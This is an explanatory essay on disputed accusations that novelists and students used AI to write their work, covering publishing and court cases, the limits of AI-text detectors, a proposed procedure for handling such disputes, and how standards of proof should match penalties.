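**Shy Girl.** In March, people on social media accused Mia Ballard of generating most of her horror novel with AI. Pangram's makers estimated that AI had written about 78% of the text. According to The Blog Herald's *Hachette pulled a horror novel from release* (2026), Hachette cancelled the American edition and stopped distributing the British one, which it had published in November 2025 after Ballard first published the novel herself. Ballard denied writing with AI. 凤凰网 reports that she said an editor had used it to revise the self-published version, and that she was seeking legal action. The Blog Herald reports only that the editor might have used it.

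No one has publicly established whether the editor did so. If the editor did, the novel could still break a rule about wording, but Ballard might not have known. The manuscript she sent to the editor would be the best evidence. If the suspicious passages were already in it, the editor did not introduce them, but if they first appear in the version the editor returned, Ballard's explanation becomes much more likely.

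**Jerry Falade's crime novel.** Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student of chemistry in Dallas, had a two-book deal with Minotaur Books, reportedly worth $2.4 million, after 14 publishers competed for the novel. On 29 July, his agents at Europa Content withdrew the manuscript. Marc Gerald, one of the agents, said the agency had questioned Falade about AI use and could no longer substantiate what he had told it. The agency indicated that parts of his account had changed. The fullest account of the case cited here is a blog post, SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026).

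Falade replied that the story, characters, structure and voice were all his own. He said he had time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book. The messages could be valuable evidence because other people presumably have copies.

The agency gave a reason for no longer vouching for the book, but SmarterArticles points out that nobody claimed to have found that an LLM wrote it. A changed account is a fair reason to ask more questions, but it can mean little in itself. For example, a writer may first say "no AI" and later remember using a grammar checker.

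*C'était ça ou mourir*, a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien about a refugee's journey from Haiti to Quebec, won the Prix du Roman Fnac and was a candidate for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary award. On 21 September, an anonymous account called "Balance ton Claude" accused Orélien of writing it almost entirely with AI. Garatynski (2026) reports in *La littérature de franchise et son made-by* that the Goncourt jury removed the novel from consideration four days later.

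The accusation was based on Pangram. The Straits Times' *Canada publisher says novelist Thelyson Orelien used AI to write novel* (2026), an AFP report, describes the result as a "100% probability" that the book contained computer-generated text. A reader could easily misread that as a claim that a computer wrote 100% of the book.

Orélien denied it, saying he had started the novel in 2017, finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019, and used AI only for research. He began documenting how he had written the novel, with help from his Quebec publisher, Boréal, but gave up in October. Boréal accepted his decision at first and was still planning a new printing, as Glorieux (2026) reported in *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel’s origins amid AI allegations*.

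Boréal then collected all the working versions and hired an outside analyst, who found "traces of AI tags in the metadata of certain documents". On 21 October it ended its relationship with Orélien and said it would not reprint the novel. In the same statement, quoted in The Canadian Press' *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author* (2026), it said it didn't know how much he had used AI and "will likely never have a definitive answer". Orélien still insisted that he had written the book, according to RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026).

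The metadata was better evidence than another scan would have been, because it doesn't depend on the author's style. It raises the probability that somebody used an AI tool on at least some of the files. But Legouge (2026), in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score*, observed that the traces do not show exactly what the AI did. A tag might come from a program that rewrote a chapter, or from one that only converted a file. Comparing each tagged file with the version before it could show which sentences had changed. A reliably dated copy of the 2019 draft would help even more.

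Orélien also admitted plagiarism in some of his early work, after journalists found near-identical paragraphs in other books and news reports. That damaged his credibility, but it is weak evidence that he used an LLM for the novel, since copying published text and generating text with an LLM are different breaches.

In November, the agent Sara O'Keefe wrote to colleagues about *Wild Horse Country*, a debut novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens. The journalist Jeff Sneider published the letter in a newsletter, and Kathleen Schmidt reprinted it on Substack. O'Keefe wrote that she had heard concerns about AI that morning. Mertens had given her eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plotting plans. When O'Keefe took her on, Mertens had also said "categorically" that she had not used AI, and the agency's contract prohibited it. O'Keefe nevertheless concluded that there was "a significant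 question-mark over the novel" and dropped it.

O'Connor Mertens denied the allegations and said her drafts, handwritten notes and research would show that she wrote the book, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Sneider reported that publishers in several countries had already bought the novel and that an American sale was close.

No one established whether the novel contains any LLM-written text. O'Keefe sent her letter on the day she heard of the concerns, which left little time to compare eleven drafts of the novel. Comparing them might have shown whether the suspicious passages developed slowly or appeared fully formed between one draft and the next, though the drafts can't prove that no LLM was involved.

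Schmidt asked why Pangram had flagged the book if two other detectors had not. The weight of those two results depends on how often the detectors miss LLM-written text. A clean result from a detector that misses 40% of such texts is only weak evidence against the flag, while one from a detector that misses 3% would be a serious reason to doubt it.

The companies involved understandably acted before anyone knew whether an LLM had written the text, since copyright may not cover such passages. An author can therefore lose a contract over doubt alone. Publishers could make this less arbitrary by stating in the contract which records the author must keep, who will examine them, and who holds the advance during a dispute.

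### Two university findings in court

Students can usually ask somebody outside the university to review a decision, so universities can't treat an accusation as a commercial risk. In early 2026, a New York state court reviewed Adelphi University's finding that a first-year student had used AI for an essay. Turnitin's detector had flagged the essay, and the student denied using AI. The judge called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear his record.

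A New York court reviewing such a decision usually considers whether the university followed its own rules and had a rational basis for its conclusion, rather than deciding for itself who wrote the essay. The procedure failed after the essay was flagged, when the university treated its suspicion as established without adequate grounds.

The Technical University of Munich won a similar case in November 2023. It had rejected a master's applicant because it believed that AI had helped to write the application essay. A detector had given the essay a score of 45%, and professors judged that its structure and polish were unlike the student writing they knew. The Administrative Court of Munich accepted this as prima facie evidence, so the applicant had to cast doubt on it. The court refused to intervene.

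The Munich decision rested on more than a detector's score, but the professors' assessment and the score were both based on style, so they were less independent than they look. An unusually polished human writer could have failed both tests. An interview about the essay would have been better additional evidence, and it would have given the applicant a realistic way to reply, since nobody can easily prove that they did not use a chatbot.

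### A procedure for disputed cases

The following procedure would suit a university, a prize or a conference. A forum can shorten it for small penalties.

1. **Flag.** Remove quotations and references, then run a named version of one detector at a threshold chosen beforehand. Record the score. Don't tell anyone who has no part in the case, because an accusation can do as much harm as a penalty.
2. **Look for a second kind of evidence.** Check quotations and references, read any metadata, and compare the text with earlier work. The person who does this should not know the score. If nothing else turns up, close the case or ask the writer an open question about how they worked.
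3. **Give notice with reasons.** Identify the clause of the rule and the passages in doubt. Name the detector, its version, the score and its false positive rate on comparable writers. Tell the writer which penalty is possible, because someone facing expulsion needs to prepare differently from someone facing a request to revise.
4. **Hear the reply.** Allow at least two weeks, and accept any of the kinds of evidence in the table above. Let the writer question the evidence and bring somebody to help. Ask specifically about editors, translators and co-authors.
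5. **Make a finding.** People who did not bring the accusation should decide. They should state the standard of proof and answer two separate questions, whether an LLM chose the words and whether the writer knew.
6. **Choose a proportionate sanction.** Consider how much of the text breaks the rule, whether the breach mattered, and whether the writer lied about it. Correcting one paragraph may be enough for one paragraph.
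7. **Allow an appeal.** Somebody new should hear it, and should be able to consider new evidence as well as mistakes in the procedure. Delay any penalty that would be hard to reverse until the appeal is over.

The two questions in step 5 may have different answers. Suppose an author proves that an editor had an LLM rewrite three chapters without telling anyone. A prize jury can withdraw the book from the competition because those chapters break its rule, without banning the author from future years. Likewise, a co-author who did not know about the LLM's use should not receive the penalty for lying.

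Institutions should also count how often step 4 or step 7 clears someone. If 30 of 100 flagged writers turn out to be innocent, the flags are right at most 70% of the time, even if the vendor reports a higher accuracy. Writers who gave up without replying shouldn't count as confirmed breaches.

### Matching the standard of proof to the penalty

A standard of proof sets how sure the decision-makers must be. Suppose p is the probability that the writer broke the rule, C is the harm of punishing an honest writer, and B is the harm of letting a breach go unpunished. Punishing does less expected harm than not punishing if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

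p > C / (B + C)

If punishing an honest writer is as bad as ignoring a breach, punishment is justified only when p, the probability that the writer broke the rule, is above 50%. If punishing an honest writer is nine times as bad, p has to be above 90%, and if it is nineteen times as bad, above 95%. Asking for an explanation harms an honest writer very little. If that harm is a quarter of the harm from ignoring a breach, p only has to be above 20% to justify asking.

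| Consequence | Standard of proof | Evidence that would normally be needed |
|---|---|---|
| A request to explain or revise | Reasonable suspicion | A flag |
| Rejection of a post that the author can revise and resubmit | More likely than not | A flag from a detector tested on similar writers, and a person's reading |
| Disqualification from a prize, or a failed course | Clear and convincing | Two kinds of evidence that would be wrong for different reasons, and the writer's reply |
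| Expulsion, a long ban or a public finding of dishonesty | Close to certain | Strong evidence of who chose the words and of what the writer knew, such as an admission or saved chatbot conversations |

With a base rate of 1% and a false positive rate of 2%, only 31% of flags are correct, which is enough only to justify asking a question. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, 65% are correct, which meets a "more likely than not" standard, but a conference that rejected every flagged paper would still reject about 50 honest ones. Even if 90% of flags were correct, one in ten expulsions based on them would be a mistake. A random hidden phrase, like those ICML used, can show with near certainty whether a reviewer used an LLM, but not what the reviewer intended.

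A panel rarely has reliable probabilities to put into the formula in a real case, so the formula is more useful for checking a policy in advance. If a competition's organisers accept that disqualifying an honest entrant would be nine times as bad as missing a cheat, they can't consistently disqualify people on flags that are right two times in three.

There is a reasonable case for using a single standard instead, because it is easier to explain and panels may not apply finer distinctions consistently. The civil courts of England and Wales ask only whether an allegation is more likely than not to be true, however serious it is, as the House of Lords confirmed in 2008. But an institution that adopts this standard should keep its penalties modest, because findings that barely meet it will be wrong almost half the time. English law itself requires proof beyond reasonable doubt before a court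 punishes a witness for contempt over a false statement.

If the evidence falls short of the standard, the institution should record that it found no breach and leave the text in place. Publishing the detector's score alongside that decision would punish the writer anyway. A judge can give a witness statement less weight without deciding whether an LLM wrote it, as the judge did in Godwin. A prize jury can't do the same, since marking a story down on suspicion would penalise its author for an unproven breach.
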